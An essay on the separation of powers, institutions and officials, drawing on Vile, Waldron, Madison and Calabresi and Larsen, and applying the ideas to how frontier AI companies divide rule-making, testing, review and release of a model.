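# Separating powers, institutions and officials: a constitutional principle and its use inside AI companies

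## Three things that can be separated: powers, institutions and officials

The separation of powers is the principle that making laws, carrying them out and judging disputes under them should belong to different parts of government, usually a legislature, an executive and a judiciary, so that no single person or group controls all three. English writers first developed it into a full theory during and after the civil war of the seventeenth century. Montesquieu's *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) made it widely influential a hundred years later, and the framers of the United States Constitution adopted a modified version. The political theorist M. J. C. Vile defends the principle in *Separation of Powers* (1986) on the grounds that when one person or group holds all legal authority, everyone else depends on that group's self-restraint, and history gives little reason to rely on it.

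Like a state, a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) makes rules, carries them out and judges whether it has kept them. Anyone who wants to divide that authority has to decide whether to separate the kinds of action, the bodies that perform them, or the people who staff those bodies. These reforms have different drawbacks, but the traditional vocabulary does not distinguish between them.

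### Five meanings of one word

Most of the confusion comes from the word "power". Vile (1998), in *Doctrine of the Separation of Powers*, counts at least five uses of it: the ability to get one's way by force or persuasion, the legal authority to do certain acts, the function of legislating, executing or judging, the agency that performs the function, and the people in that agency. He tries to write "function", "agency" or "person" instead. The French jurist Michel Troper, writing on Montesquieu, finds the same ambiguity in legal language generally, where "legislative power" may mean the making of laws, the authority to make them, or the parliament that makes them.

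The demand that the judicial power be separate from the executive power could mean that judging a case is a different activity from enforcing the law, that courts should be separate from ministries, or that no judge may also be a minister. A state can meet one of these demands and fail the other two. Virginia's constitution of 1776, quoted by Vile, combines two rules in one sentence: no department may exercise the powers of another, and no person may exercise the powers of more than one at the same time. James Madison later warned about all the powers of government gathered "in the same hands", which could mean the same institution or the same person.

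A power, or function, is the authority to do one kind of act, such as making rules or judging whether people kept them. An institution is a lasting body with its own authority and procedures, such as a court or an audit department. Institutions contain offices, which are posts that outlast the people who hold them, and an official is a person who holds an office. Separation of personnel means that different institutions or functions must have different people. The usual way to ensure this is an incompatibility rule, which forbids one person to hold two specified offices at once.

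### The pure doctrine and its parts

Vile assembled what he called the "pure doctrine" as a fixed standard against which to measure real writers and constitutions. Few people have ever accepted all of it, and fewer have tried to practise it. It holds that political liberty requires three branches of government, that each must keep to its own function, and that no individual may belong to more than one. According to the doctrine, if these conditions are met, each branch will check the others and no group will control the whole machinery of the state.

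People who work in an agency pick up its procedures and traditions, care what their colleagues think, and in time acquire an interest in the agency's standing. The argument for separate agencies rests on this tendency. Vile thought it could produce some internal check even where the agencies' memberships overlap, but he offers no measurement of how often that happens.

Separating functions is harder, because the doctrine includes the factual claim that every act of government is an act of legislating, executing or judging. These categories are more abstract than a list of government's tasks, such as keeping the peace or building roads, and the claim has not held up well. *Constitutionalism and the Separation of Powers* (Vile, 1998), which contains the chapter on the pure doctrine, argues that nearly every official act mixes all three functions. A judge in a common-law country applies a rule,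 decides what it means, and sets a precedent that other courts will follow. A police officer who decides not to enforce a rule has interpreted it, and usually nobody reviews the interpretation. Vile concluded that a constitution can give an institution the dominant part in a function, but probably cannot give it the only part.

The third kind of separation is the separation of persons. Under the pure doctrine of the separation of powers, no one may serve in more than one branch of government. Vile says this requirement distinguishes advocates of the doctrine from people who support only the general idea, and he notes that many loosely treat it as the whole of the separation of powers.

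Vile saw the greatest theoretical difficulty in the last part, the claim that a check results. Under the pure doctrine, the branches do not act on one another, since that would interfere with another's function, so there is no remedy if a branch oversteps its own. Constitution-makers therefore added checks and balances, borrowed from an older body of thought. These arrangements let one institution block or correct another, as with a president's veto over legislation or a legislature's power of impeachment. Each gives one branch a limited share in another's function, and so departs from the pure doctrine to serve the doctrine's goal.

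### How the parts come apart

Vile remarked that it is easy to imagine distinct agencies with distinct functions "manned by the same persons". Britain's Lord Chancellor long came close to being an example. Before the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, he sat in the cabinet, presided over the House of Lords and headed the judiciary; the Act gave the last two roles to a Lord Speaker and the Lord Chief Justice, according to UK Parliament's *Lord Chancellor*. The example is imperfect because the institutions also overlapped. The House of Lords acted as a court, and the Lord Chancellor was its senior judge. Talalay (2023), in *The Lord Chancellor, the independence of the judiciary*, calls the old arrangement highly irregular, but doubts that the reforms were as clear a gain for judicial independence as they first seemed. Vile, writing decades before the change, thought professional opinion restrained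 the Lord Chancellor, because lawyers expected him to be impartial as a judge, and most of them worked outside government and would have quickly denounced him for using the bench for party ends.

Vile used the term "partial separation of persons" for an arrangement between complete overlap and none, in which some people may belong to more than one branch but the branches cannot have identical membership. Its effect depends on how many people may overlap, which people, and with what authority. In Britain, the *House of Commons Disqualification Act 1975* bars judges, civil servants, police officers and members of the regular armed forces from membership of the House of Commons. Ministers may be members, but no more than 95 of them may sit and vote at one time, and if a new appointment takes the number over the limit, the new minister has to stay out until it falls. Vile used an extreme case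 to explain why the number matters. If every member of the Commons were a minister or a civil servant, the House would still meet and vote on laws, but its part in making them would be a formality. The American rule is far stricter than the British one, since nobody who holds a federal office may sit in Congress.

Troper divides the classical doctrine differently, into a rule of specialisation and a rule of independence. A specialised body performs only one function. A body is independent if the other bodies cannot dismiss its members and, less importantly, did not appoint them, do not fund them and cannot prosecute them. In the usual classification, which he reports, British institutions are specialised but dependent, since the Commons can bring down the cabinet and the prime minister can start the process of dissolving the Commons. The American president and Congress are independent but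 share functions. So two institutions can have different functions and entirely different staff while one still has the power to dismiss the other's members.

### Who decides in a company

In an ordinary company, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The board oversees the company on their behalf, appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and approves the largest decisions. The chief executive runs the business day to day and chooses most of the senior staff. Frontier AI companies have added a safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests its models for and what must happen if it finds them. Like a statute, a framework sets general rules before particular cases arise. But unlike most people subject to a statute, the company wrote the rules it must obey and can usually amend them.

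### One release decision, arranged four ways

Suppose such a company has trained a model that is good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. Someone must write the rule for releasing it, and the rule forbids release if the model breaks into more than 5 of 100 practice networks. Someone must run the test, in which the model breaks into 7. Someone must judge whether the result satisfies the rule. This is difficult because in 3 of the 7 cases a tester had given the model a hint that an ordinary user would not have had, and the author of the rule never thought about hints. If those cases are left out, the model passes with 4. Someone must then release the model or hold it back, when a rival is about to launch. And if a stranger later uses the model to break into a hospital's records, someone must find out what went wrong.

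If the chief executive has all five jobs and no set procedure, she can raise the limit to 8 after seeing the result, drop the hinted cases, or release the model anyway and conclude afterwards that the hospital was careless. She need not be dishonest to do any of this, since each step may seem reasonable to her at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constitutionalism* describes an imaginary monarch in this position, called Rex, whose constitution consists of a single rule granting him unlimited power. Under this arrangement, no department can hide a result from another, decisions come quickly, and it is clear who was responsible after a disaster. But the only protections against a bad decision by the chief executive are her own restraint and whatever the board or the law can do from outside.

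She could also keep all five jobs but have to follow five procedures. She must send the rule to the board before testing starts, run the test from a fixed script and keep every log, write down the reasons for her verdict, wait a week before release, and answer a standard list of questions after any serious failure. This separates the functions without separating institutions or people. She can no longer change the limit after the result without leaving a record, and she is less likely to skip a step in a hurry. Vile considered procedure a very old check on power in its own right, one that theorists of the separation of powers seldom connected with their doctrine.

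The chief executive can still choose how to interpret the rule. The encyclopedia's second monarch, Regina, has all of Rex's powers except that she may not make laws about religion, and she is also the judge of whether she has done so. She can order all shops to close on Sundays and say the purpose is rest. The chief executive can likewise write "hinted cases do not count" and give a respectable reason. According to the encyclopedia entry, such a rule is not empty, because what it requires may differ from what Regina says it requires, and New Zealand's parliament has generally kept to constitutional limits that no court may enforce against it. That seems right, but a parliament legislates in public, where voters and opponents can object, while a company's test logs may stay private. The procedures also don't correct honest oversights. If the chief executive overlooked a way of misusing the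 model when she wrote the rule, she will probably overlook it again when she designs the test.

The third arrangement has five departments, for policy, testing, review, release and incidents, each with its own staff and methods. One executive heads policy and review, another heads release and incidents, and a third heads testing. If Vile was right about institutional interest, this arrangement already makes results harder to hide. Testers who take pride in their methods may protest when an executive discards three of their results, and dozens of people know what those results were. An executive who wanted to hide the number 7 would need cooperation or silence from people with professional reputations to protect.

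The overlaps still leave two weak points. The executive who wrote the limit also decides what it meant, and the executive who released the model also investigates the release. John Sadler complained in 1649, in a passage Vile quotes, that lawmakers who judge breaches of their own laws "seem to be judges in their own cause", and both executives are in roughly that position. Other pairings would do less harm. If one person had headed both testing and incidents, the company would have gained from shared technical skill, but she would have been slow to find fault with her own tests when investigating. A company that cannot afford five heads could therefore copy the British method and write a short incompatibility rule for the worst pairs, starting with release and review.

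In the last arrangement, five different people head the five departments. The head of release, who wants to beat the rival to market, no longer has any say over whether hinted cases count, and the head of incidents has no launch of her own to defend. One person's dishonesty or blind spot is now less likely to affect the whole process. But the process takes longer, and a task may be left undone because two departments each believe it belongs to the other.

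This arrangement can still fail in several ways. The five heads may all want the same launch, perhaps because they all hold shares. They may all report to a chief executive who can dismiss them, in which case they have specialisation without Troper's independence. The functions also overlap, much as Vile said they do in government. For example, a tester who decides how large a hint to allow has in effect written part of the rule. Finally, having separate heads does not by itself stop the head of release from publishing the model without waiting for a verdict. That requires a positive check, such as a release system that will not run without the reviewer's approval.

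Troper raises a further difficulty, which he takes from the French jurist Raymond Carré de Malberg and considers unanswerable. Specialised bodies can balance one another only if their functions are of equal rank, and they are not, because whoever carries out or applies a rule is subordinate to whoever makes it. In the company, the head of policy can respond to a verdict of "7, no release" by changing the limit to 8, and the reviewer, who can only apply the rule, must then approve the release. Troper finds a solution in Montesquieu's account of England, where the king could restrain the two houses of Parliament because his veto made him part of the legislature. He could not have restrained them if he had only executed their laws. The company's equivalent would be a rule that nobody may change the limit for a model already in testing unless the head of review consents. That would give review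 a share in writing the rules, which the pure doctrine forbids.

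## The case for dividing powers among institutions

Two arguments support giving legislative, executive and judicial powers to separate institutions. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that a government treats people better when it makes a general rule, then judges a case under it, then enforces the judgment, than when it does all three at once. James Madison argued that officials try to take more authority than they have, and that only other officials with authority of their own can stop them. The two arguments are compatible, but they have different requirements, and an objection that weakens one may barely affect the other.

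### What separation adds to dividing and checking power

Waldron (2013), in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice*, distinguishes three principles that most writers conflate. The division of power is meant to prevent any one person, group or agency from holding too much authority. Checks and balances require one body to agree before another can act, or allow one body to veto another's actions. The separation of powers, in Waldron's narrow sense, keeps legislating, judging and administering apart because they are different kinds of work.

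Suppose a country replaced its king with five regional governors, each of whom made the laws, judged the cases and commanded the police in his own region. This would divide power, since no governor could do as much harm as the king. If any two governors could veto a third's decision, the country would also have checks and balances. But everyone would still live under one man who did all three jobs. A country can also separate these jobs without giving anyone a veto over the legislature. The legislature may be supreme and still confine itself to general laws, leaving judging and enforcement to others. Waldron finds this arrangement in John Locke, and thinks Vile was wrong to count legislative supremacy against Locke as a theorist of separation.

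Any division of power, including the five governors, limits the damage a corrupt official can do and lets a citizen who gets nowhere with one office try another. These are good reasons to divide power, but they don't explain why judging in particular should be separate from legislating. Waldron thinks the classic writers hardly explained it either. Montesquieu warned that a judge with legislative power would have arbitrary power over the citizens, "for the judge would be the legislator", but Waldron points out that this only describes the arrangement again.

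### A baker and an underweight loaf

Eighteenth-century European writers liked to portray Turkish judges, or cadis, as punishing wrongdoers on the spot. In Jeremy Bentham's version, which Waldron quotes, a cadi passes a baker's shop, finds the bread underweight and has the baker hanged. Bentham remarked that if the cadi intends the hanging as a warning to other bakers, it is itself a sort of law against selling underweight bread. Whether or not any Ottoman judge behaved like this, the story illustrates government without separate stages, because the cadi legislates, judges and punishes in one act.

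Under what Waldron calls "articulated" government, the process starts long before any official deals with this baker. A legislature debates underweight loaves in general, including how light a loaf may be, whether an honest mistake counts and how heavy the penalty should be. Suppose it sets a fine for any loaf more than 5 per cent below its marked weight. The government publishes the law. Bakers buy better scales or make their loaves a little heavier, and inspectors work out how many loaves to sample and how often.

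Some months later an inspector finds a loaf that is 8 per cent light and brings a charge. The baker tells the court that the loaf met the standard when he took it out of the oven but then dried out on the shelf. The court has to decide whether this is true and whether the statute refers to the weight at baking or at sale. If the baker loses, he has time to appeal before an official collects the fine. Waldron counts ten stages in a process of this kind, though he attaches no importance to the number.

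The baker could learn the rule in advance and change how he worked. He, or someone like him, could object while the legislature was debating, and he could answer the charge in person. The cadi would have denied him all three. The stages channel the government's action and slow it down, which gives people chances to intervene. Waldron does not claim that the result will be milder or that the government will do less.

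A nobleman's servants beat Voltaire, and he was imprisoned in the Bastille after he complained. Even if Voltaire had deserved the beating, Waldron says, it should have had to wait for a statute, a hearing and a formal decision to carry out the sentence. Even a leader whom voters have just elected for her promises about bread must turn those promises into a general law and leave the courts to apply it.

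Waldron's other justification is that each function has its own integrity, because each calls for a way of thinking that does not suit the others. A legislator should ask what rule would be fair to bakers and their customers in general. If she has one baker in mind, the debate will become an argument about him, and nobody will do the general thinking that a legislature exists to do. In the years after the American Revolution, state legislatures passed resolutions that put named people out of business or confiscated their estates. The United States Constitution forbids such legislative punishments, which lawyers call bills of attainder.

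Judges can also depart from their role. In *Liversidge v. Anderson*, a 1942 British case about liberty in wartime, Lord Atkin complained in dissent of judges who were "more executive minded than the executive". Waldron finds it harder to show that other bodies corrupt the executive's function, and he concedes that his examples, such as the complaint that one cannot hold hearings on a battlefield, are weaker.

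None of this yet proves that the stages need separate institutions. During the Troubles in Northern Ireland, judges in the Diplock courts often tried criminal cases without a jury. A judge sitting alone would formally direct himself on the law, as he would have directed jurors, then make his findings of fact, and then pass sentence. Waldron calls this a separation "in thought", and it seems to have been more than a ritual. But the judge combined only two jobs, his own and the jury's, and he could not change the criminal law during a trial.

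Thomas Hobbes wanted his all-powerful sovereign to publish laws and set up courts rather than decide each case as he pleased. But Hobbes also wrote that a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him was never bound by it. If the ruler's cousin owned a bakery that sold underweight bread, the ruler could raise the permitted shortfall to 10 per cent during an inspection. Waldron concludes from such cases that the constitutional tradition was wise to insist on separating institutions, offices and personnel, and not to rely on rulers to keep their own functions distinct.

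Locke gives a more direct reason to put the functions in different hands. Legislators who must live under their own laws have a motive to keep those laws bearable. An assembly that includes bakers, for example, is unlikely to impose the death penalty for selling underweight bread. Legislators lose that motive if they also decide whom to enforce the laws against, because they can pass a cruel law and exempt themselves and their friends. Waldron grants that separation is imperfect protection. A fanatic may accept the burden of his own law, and legislators can write a law so that it falls on people of another race or sex. They may also have an understanding with the officials who enforce it. Even so, Locke's argument supports separate bodies more strongly than the argument from stages does, because it explains why a careful and orderly ruler who kept every stage distinct would still be a danger.

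### Madison on why written boundaries fail

Madison, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published *The Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays, in 1787 and 1788 to argue for ratifying the Constitution. Opponents of the Constitution complained that it mixed the departments of government together. In number 47 Madison agreed with them that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands was tyranny, "whether of one, a few, or many", even if the people had elected them. But he argued that Montesquieu had wanted only a limited separation, which allowed the departments to share some powers. Waldron complains that number 47 never explains how separation protects liberty. That is fair, but Madison makes most of that argument in numbers 48 and 51.

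Federalist No. 48 discusses what keeps a department within its constitutional limits. Several American states had relied on the text alone. Madison called such provisions "parchment barriers" and did not expect them to stop officials who wanted more power. Recent history gave his view some support. The historian Edward Corwin, whom Vile and Waldron both quote, judged that the early state constitutions' recognition of the separation of powers was "verbal merely". In practice it meant little more than a ban on holding two offices. The legislature could still do a judge's work, even though its members could not be judges, and legislatures in this period were confiscating estates by resolution.

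Vile's distinction between negative and positive checks helps explain what had gone wrong. The pure doctrine relies on a negative check, which is the mere existence of several independent bodies. A veto or an impeachment is a positive check, because one body uses it to act on another.

Suppose an assembly dislikes a baker and passes a resolution that declares him a cheat and gives his shop to the town. Under a purely negative check, the court and the governor still exist. But nobody needs to bring a case to the court, because the assembly has already given the verdict, and the governor must carry out what the assembly enacts. A judge can only protest that the assembly has taken over her job.

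The negative check offers some protection. As long as the assembly passes only general laws, it cannot ruin the baker unless a prosecutor and a court cooperate, and either may refuse. But this protection lasts only while the assembly chooses to stay within its function, and Madison was worried about assemblies that encroach.

With positive checks, the governor can veto the resolution before it takes effect, or the court can refuse to treat it as law and can order the town to return the shop. If the governor seized the shop without legal authority, the assembly could impeach and remove him. In each case, one body can act against another without first persuading it that it has done wrong.

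Officials need a reason to use their power to resist other branches, so Madison, in *Federalist No. 51*, wanted to give the members of each department personal motives as well as constitutional means. A governor whose salary depends on the assembly will probably sign the resolution against the baker. Madison wrote that if judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Teaching American History's *Federalist No. 51*, a modern summary of the essay, lists appointments alongside salaries and says that members of one branch should not choose those of another, with certain exceptions.

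Madison also hoped to use officials' pride by tying "the interest of the man" to "the constitutional rights of the place". A governor who lets the assembly do his job makes his own position less important, so an ambitious governor will defend his office even if he cares nothing for the people it protects. The design can work without good people, and Madison remarked that if men were angels they would need no government. But it assumes that officials identify their own standing with that of their office. A common objection to this assumption is that politicians are more loyal to their party than to their institution.

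Madison called institutional devices "auxiliary precautions". The primary control on government was its dependence on the people. The Irish legal scholar Eoin Carolan, in *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers?*, thinks modern lawyers have neglected this part of the argument. A body can hold out against another only if enough of the public accepts its right to. Madison thought the Senate could not keep even its constitutional authority against the House of Representatives unless it won public support through wise policy. In the baker's case, a governor whom the voters despise may have a veto but not dare to use it.

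Carolan also doubts that ambition reliably produces accountability. Rival institutions may share an interest in settling their differences in private, as in the European Union's trilogues, the closed meetings in which its institutions negotiate over legislation. Madison's mechanism does not rule out such bargains, since every participant may gain more influence from them than from an open fight. Carolan proposes giving each institution a formal right to demand answers from the others and enough public standing to make those demands effective.

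### Purity or entanglement

Waldron's argument favours keeping the functions of government separate, while Madison's favours giving institutions a part in one another's work. A constitution can usually do some of both, but sometimes it has to choose. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), one house of Congress had used a statutory power, available to either house, to override the immigration authorities' decision to let a particular man stay in the country. The Supreme Court struck down that power. A critic whom Carolan quotes accused the Court, in this and a later case, of "enforcing separation for the sake of separation" and encouraging the executive to grow.

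A follower of Madison can regret the loss of a check on the executive. On Waldron's principles the check looks much worse, because it let a legislative body decide what should happen to one named person. Neither view rests on confusion, because Congress could oversee the immigration authorities in this way only by deciding individual cases, which legislatures do badly. Someone has to judge whether avoiding that problem matters more than keeping the check.

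### Whether anyone can sort the functions

All of this assumes that people can tell legislating, executing and judging apart. Vile already doubted that they can be cleanly distinguished, and the legal scholar Aileen Kavanagh takes this doubt further in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers*. Courts write rules about procedure and costs, which is a kind of legislation, and they manage their own buildings. Legislatures resolve disputes over contempt and breach of privilege, much as a court would. Ministers make large amounts of delegated legislation, and in many countries they also lead the preparation of statutes.

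Kavanagh does not think the problem is solved by saying that each branch has a core function and performs others only marginally. She considers this an improvement, but argues that people cannot agree on what the core functions are. In most modern states, the executive initiates policies at least as much as it carries them out. Many political scientists think that legislatures mainly scrutinise and approve what ministers propose. A court's core function might be to settle disputes, to uphold the rule of law or to hold the other branches to account.

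She also objects to the idea that each branch should keep to itself. Legislators often use vague words on purpose. The bread statute might permit "a reasonable allowance for drying" and leave the courts to decide how much is reasonable. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls this sort of delegation a "directed power", since the legislature sets the aim and another body decides what the aim requires. A court that fixes the allowance at 3 per cent makes a rule without intruding on another branch's role, because the legislature meant the court to set the figure.

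Carolan's objection is more political. He thinks functional boundaries are too vague to hold under pressure, and that few citizens feel strongly about them. A court that says "this is a judicial function" will rarely win a public quarrel with a leader who claims to speak for the people. Several scholars have proposed longer lists of functions, with four or more branches, and Carolan agrees that these describe modern government better. But he does not expect them to restrain anybody, because an ombudsman or an integrity commission with a vaguely defined function would be just as unlikely to win such a quarrel.

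These objections weaken Waldron's argument much more than Madison's. Someone who wants to block the assembly's resolution does not need to know whether the body that blocks it is judicial, quasi-judicial or something else. Waldron himself says that this classification is unimportant for checking power but all-important for separating functions.

Waldron replies that the principle does not require each branch to have sole control of its function. An agency inside the executive may write the bread regulations, provided that rule-making is a separate stage from inspections and hearings, with its own procedure. He admits that judicial law-making is a real difficulty, because the baker learns that the allowance is 3 per cent only when the court applies it to his own loaf. He even allows that the whole principle may be obsolete. If it is, he thinks people should still understand what they have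 given up.

Another reply is to assign offices, rather than functions, to branches. Kavanagh cites the American legal scholar Thomas Merrill's description of the traditional view, in which each function belongs to one branch. In a 1991 article in the *Supreme Court Review*, Merrill himself interpreted the American principle more narrowly, as requiring that every federal office belong to one of the three branches. On this reading, Congress may not create a fourth branch, and what an office may do depends on particular clauses of the Constitution rather than on a general theory of functions.

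Merrill's version is much easier to apply, because it is usually simpler to find out which branch an office belongs to than to decide what kind of act its holder has performed. It also requires much less, since a single executive agency could write the bread rule, charge the baker and hear his case unless a specific clause forbade it. This might satisfy a lawyer who has to decide whether an agency is constitutional, but the baker would still have most of the complaints Waldron makes on his behalf.

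Kavanagh keeps more of the original idea. She would give each task to the body whose membership and procedures suit it, and accept that several bodies will share a function. An elected assembly should set the permitted shortfall because it can hear from bakers and customers and has to answer to both. A court should decide the baker's case because it is independent of both him and the inspector. Both institutions may make law, but the assembly can introduce a rule with no precedent, while the court has to build on existing law, usually in small steps. Kavanagh adds checks and balances to this division of labour because a body that suits its task may still abuse its power.

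Her account leaves some hard cases, such as judicial decisions that change the law more than many statutes do, but it moves the argument to things people can observe. We can find out whether the members of a body face election, or whether both sides had a hearing, without first settling what legislation essentially is. Her account also explains why nobody would be content to scatter powers among institutions at random, even though this would prevent their concentration.

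Kavanagh's account of relations between the branches has a drawback. She sees them as partners in a joint enterprise who owe one another respect, and who should sometimes refrain from public criticism that would stop another branch from doing its job well. Madison would probably have worried about this, because a court that wants to stay on good terms with the assembly has a reason to say nothing about the baker's shop.

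### Who works in the institutions

These writers say much more about what institutions should do than about who should work in them. Kavanagh thinks some separation of personnel is wise, because people who review their own decisions tend to be biased. But she accepts that one person may wear "two hats" if they keep the roles apart in thought, and she cites the argument that British judges who sat in the House of Lords brought useful legal knowledge to legislation. Waldron, discussing agencies that both make and apply rules, says that the processes, and "perhaps even the personnel", should be separate. Merrill's rule assigns every office to a branch but does not by itself settle how many offices one person may hold.

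Carolan uses events in Hungary to show that a government can carefully observe the formal boundaries between institutions and still take control of another institution. The government lowered the retirement age for sitting judges, which removed 274 of them. A new National Judicial Office with wide powers over the courts then had hundreds of vacancies to fill. The European Commission challenged the lower age as unlawful discrimination at the European Union's Court of Justice and won. The government was still able to remake the judiciary with judges it preferred, and the Commission eventually declared that Hungary had complied. The courts remained a separate institution and kept deciding cases throughout.

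Madison's mechanism depends even more directly on individuals. He expected an official to defend the rights of his office because his own ambition was tied to it, and this works best if he holds only one office. If the governor also led the assembly, the constitution could still give him a veto, but he would have little reason to use it against the resolution that took away the baker's shop.

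## The case for one person, one office

The United States Constitution bars federal office-holders from sitting in Congress, so an executive official cannot also lead the legislature. This rule, known as the Incompatibility Clause, received little attention from scholars for two centuries. In *One Person, One Office*, Calabresi and Larsen (1994) ranked the principle behind it with federalism and checks and balances as one of the main structural features of American government.

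Calabresi and Larsen also noticed how little the Incompatibility Clause covers. It lets one person be a federal judge and an executive officer at the same time, hold both a state and a federal office, or even sit in both the House and the Senate. John Marshall was both secretary of state and chief justice for about a month in 1801. The framers knew Virginia's broader rule of 1776 but did not copy it. Calabresi and Larsen conclude that the original design separated institutions much more than it separated people.

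Two proposals at the Philadelphia convention would have kept judges out of other federal offices, but the delegates debated neither. Virginia's ratifying convention later asked for an amendment that would do the same, which the First Congress declined to adopt. Calabresi and Larsen call the omission deliberate. The lack of debate doesn't prove this, since both proposals were part of larger packages and the delegates may have overlooked them. Their explanation is still plausible. Americans in 1787 had only begun to think of the judiciary as a fully separate branch, and some delegates wanted to use judges' skills elsewhere. Madison, for instance, wanted judges to join the president in a council that would revise legislation.

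### Offices in exchange for votes

The clause began as a rule against bribery. After the revolution of 1688 the English king needed Parliament's support, but he still controlled offices, pensions and titles. He could give a member of Parliament a well-paid post and expect the member's vote in return, and members without posts voted with the king in the hope of getting one. In 1701 Parliament barred everyone with an office or pension from the Crown from the House of Commons, but replaced the ban before it took effect. Under the compromise of 1705, a member who became a minister had to resign his seat and win it back from the voters. Britain kept this rule until the early twentieth century.

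Royal governors bought support in the American colonial assemblies in the same way. After independence, every state constitution except those of New York and South Carolina strictly separated service in the legislature from service in the executive. The stated purpose of New Jersey's ban was to preserve the legislature "from all suspicion of corruption". Only Virginia's ban was worded in terms of the separation of powers.

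The federal clause's position also suggests that it is an ethics rule. It appears in a section about congressional pay, in the same sentence as the Ineligibility Clause, which stops members of Congress from taking a civil office that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, during their current term.

Some delegates at Philadelphia wanted a stricter rule. The Virginia Plan would have barred members of Congress from holding other state or federal offices during their term and for some time afterwards. Its opponents worried that able people would not stand for Congress if serving there kept them out of other offices. They also thought that a president with no offices to give would be, in John Mercer's words, "a mere phantom of authority". The delegates compromised by letting a member accept an office but requiring him to give up his seat. Luther Martin of Maryland thought this nearly worthless,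 because the member would have given his votes in exchange for the office before he received it, and his successor would want an office just as much.

### How an ethics rule strengthened the president

The framers expected the clause to weaken the president. Calabresi and Larsen argue that it did the opposite.

Suppose the clause did not exist and a president needed votes for his budget. The senator who chairs the armed services committee offers to deliver them if he makes her secretary of defence and lets her keep her seat. He agrees, and she now runs both the department and the committee that oversees it. If she ignores his orders, he can legally dismiss her, but he would lose her votes on everything else. After a few more such bargains, his cabinet would be made up of committee chairs, and he would have little control over it.

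The clause prevents the bargain even when the president wants to make it. The senator can still become secretary of defence, but she has to leave the Senate, and so loses the votes that made her hard to refuse or dismiss. Removing this option strengthens the president's position, much as a time lock on a safe gives robbers less reason to threaten the shopkeeper.

Calabresi and Larsen go further, claiming that the clause has "almost single handedly" kept parliamentary government out of the United States, but their own footnotes make this hard to accept. They compare an America without the clause to France, where the president loses most of his domestic power when his opponents control the National Assembly. But France also requires ministers to give up their parliamentary seats. Ministers in Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden may not sit in parliament either, yet they answer to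 it, and political scientists classify these governments as parliamentary.

Ministers there are separate from parliament but not independent of it in Troper's sense. The American president is independent mainly because he is elected separately and serves a fixed term. The Incompatibility Clause protects this independence against bargains like the senator's, but it probably did not create it.

### Do the reasons hold up?

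Calabresi and Larsen use this history to make a general case for one person, one office. They say the principle prevents conflicts of interest and corruption, protects weak institutions from strong ones, and makes officials compete. These benefits have different causes, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The most obvious reason to limit each person to one office is to avoid conflicts of interest. A secretary of defence who also represented a shipbuilding district would have to decide where the navy builds its ships. If she chose her own district, nobody could be sure she had chosen it on merit, and if she chose another, her voters might punish her. Even if she were honest, she could be unable to serve both her district and the country. Calabresi and Larsen add that citizens whose representative sat in the cabinet would have more influence than everyone else.

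But this reason is only as strong as the conflict between the two offices. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), opponents of the Vietnam War sued because 107 members of Congress also belonged to the military reserves. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had no injury of their own, so it never decided whether a reservist holds an "office" under the clause. A legislator in the reserves has some interest in military pay, but far less power over the armed forces than a legislator who runs the defence department. A rule that only counts offices treats the two alike. It also misses conflicts from shareholdings or a spouse's job.

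The evidence on corruption is mixed, and Calabresi and Larsen give the clause a C+ for preventing it. One study they cite covered 1,567 senior executive appointments by five presidents, from Franklin Roosevelt to Lyndon Johnson. Former members of Congress filled 6 per cent of the posts, though they made up 16 per cent of cabinet secretaries. Another study found that of 357 representatives who left the House between 1966 and 1974, only four received federal executive appointments and three became federal judges. A member who voted with the president in the hope of a job was therefore unlikely to get one, and would have to give up the seat to take it.

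We can't tell from these figures how much credit the clause deserves. The framers also gave Congress, rather than the president, the power to create offices, and this alone limits what a president can hand out. Presidents can also reward people close to a member. Rufus King warned the convention that a legislator who could not take an office would seek one for his son or his brother. Calabresi and Larsen name about twenty congressional spouses who held federal posts, mostly under Reagan, the elder Bush and Clinton. They argue that the clause is easy to get around, not that these people were unqualified. The Articles of Confederation had tried to prevent this by forbidding a delegate to hold a federal office whose pay went to him or to "another for his benefit".

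Elbridge Gerry answered King that a legislator will usually go further for his own advancement than for his brother's. This seems right, though it would mean that the clause only reduces the trade in offices and doesn't end it.

Calabresi and Larsen's most original argument is that a ban on joint office always helps the weaker of the two institutions it separates, because the stronger one could otherwise put its own people into the weaker. British history fits this well. In the eighteenth century, ministers in the Commons helped the king manage Parliament. By the late nineteenth century, the balance of power had changed, and the parliamentary majority used ministers in the Commons to control what had been the king's government.

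Another of their examples comes from American federalism. In 1787 the defenders of the states opposed a ban on holding state and federal office together, when the states were the stronger governments. By 1994 the federal government was far stronger, and 47 of the 50 state constitutions forbade state officers to hold federal office.

A handful of cases is still too few to justify "always". Observers often judge which institution is stronger by which one ended up in control, so the claim is nearly impossible to refute. Lloyd Cutler, a former White House counsel who campaigned to repeal the clause, expected joint office to help presidents get their programmes through Congress. Settling the disagreement would require measuring each side's strength before a rule changed, perhaps by its control over money and appointments, and then seeing who gained.

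The remaining argument is about competition. If two people hold the two offices, each has to persuade the other, and Calabresi and Larsen expect this to produce better policy. One person holding both offices cannot provide an independent second opinion, but two people may not provide one either if they belong to the same party and owe their careers to the same patron. Calabresi and Larsen do not measure how often separate office-holders disagree, and they concede that it would be virtually impossible to prove that the clause has kept the country from tyranny.

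A person who holds several offices may not have time to do the work of each. This more ordinary reason for limiting people to one office may deserve more weight than it usually gets. Colonial Americans complained about men who collected salaries for duties they never performed, and under the early Massachusetts constitution one man reportedly held six executive posts at once.

### Choosing how strict to be

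Suppose a state legislator receives an offer to run the highways department. The law could forbid the appointment for her whole term. This stops her from creating a comfortable job and then taking it, which is why the Ineligibility Clause forbids members of Congress to move into offices that were recently created or given higher pay. But Roger Sherman pointed out that a legislator could get around such a rule by creating a new office, having an existing official moved into it, and taking the post he left behind.

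The law could instead let her accept the job but end her membership of the legislature when she does. This is the usual rule for the US Congress. It is simple because nobody has to investigate her motives or decide which of her votes were suspect. But, as Luther Martin saw, she can still vote to please the governor while she waits for the offer.

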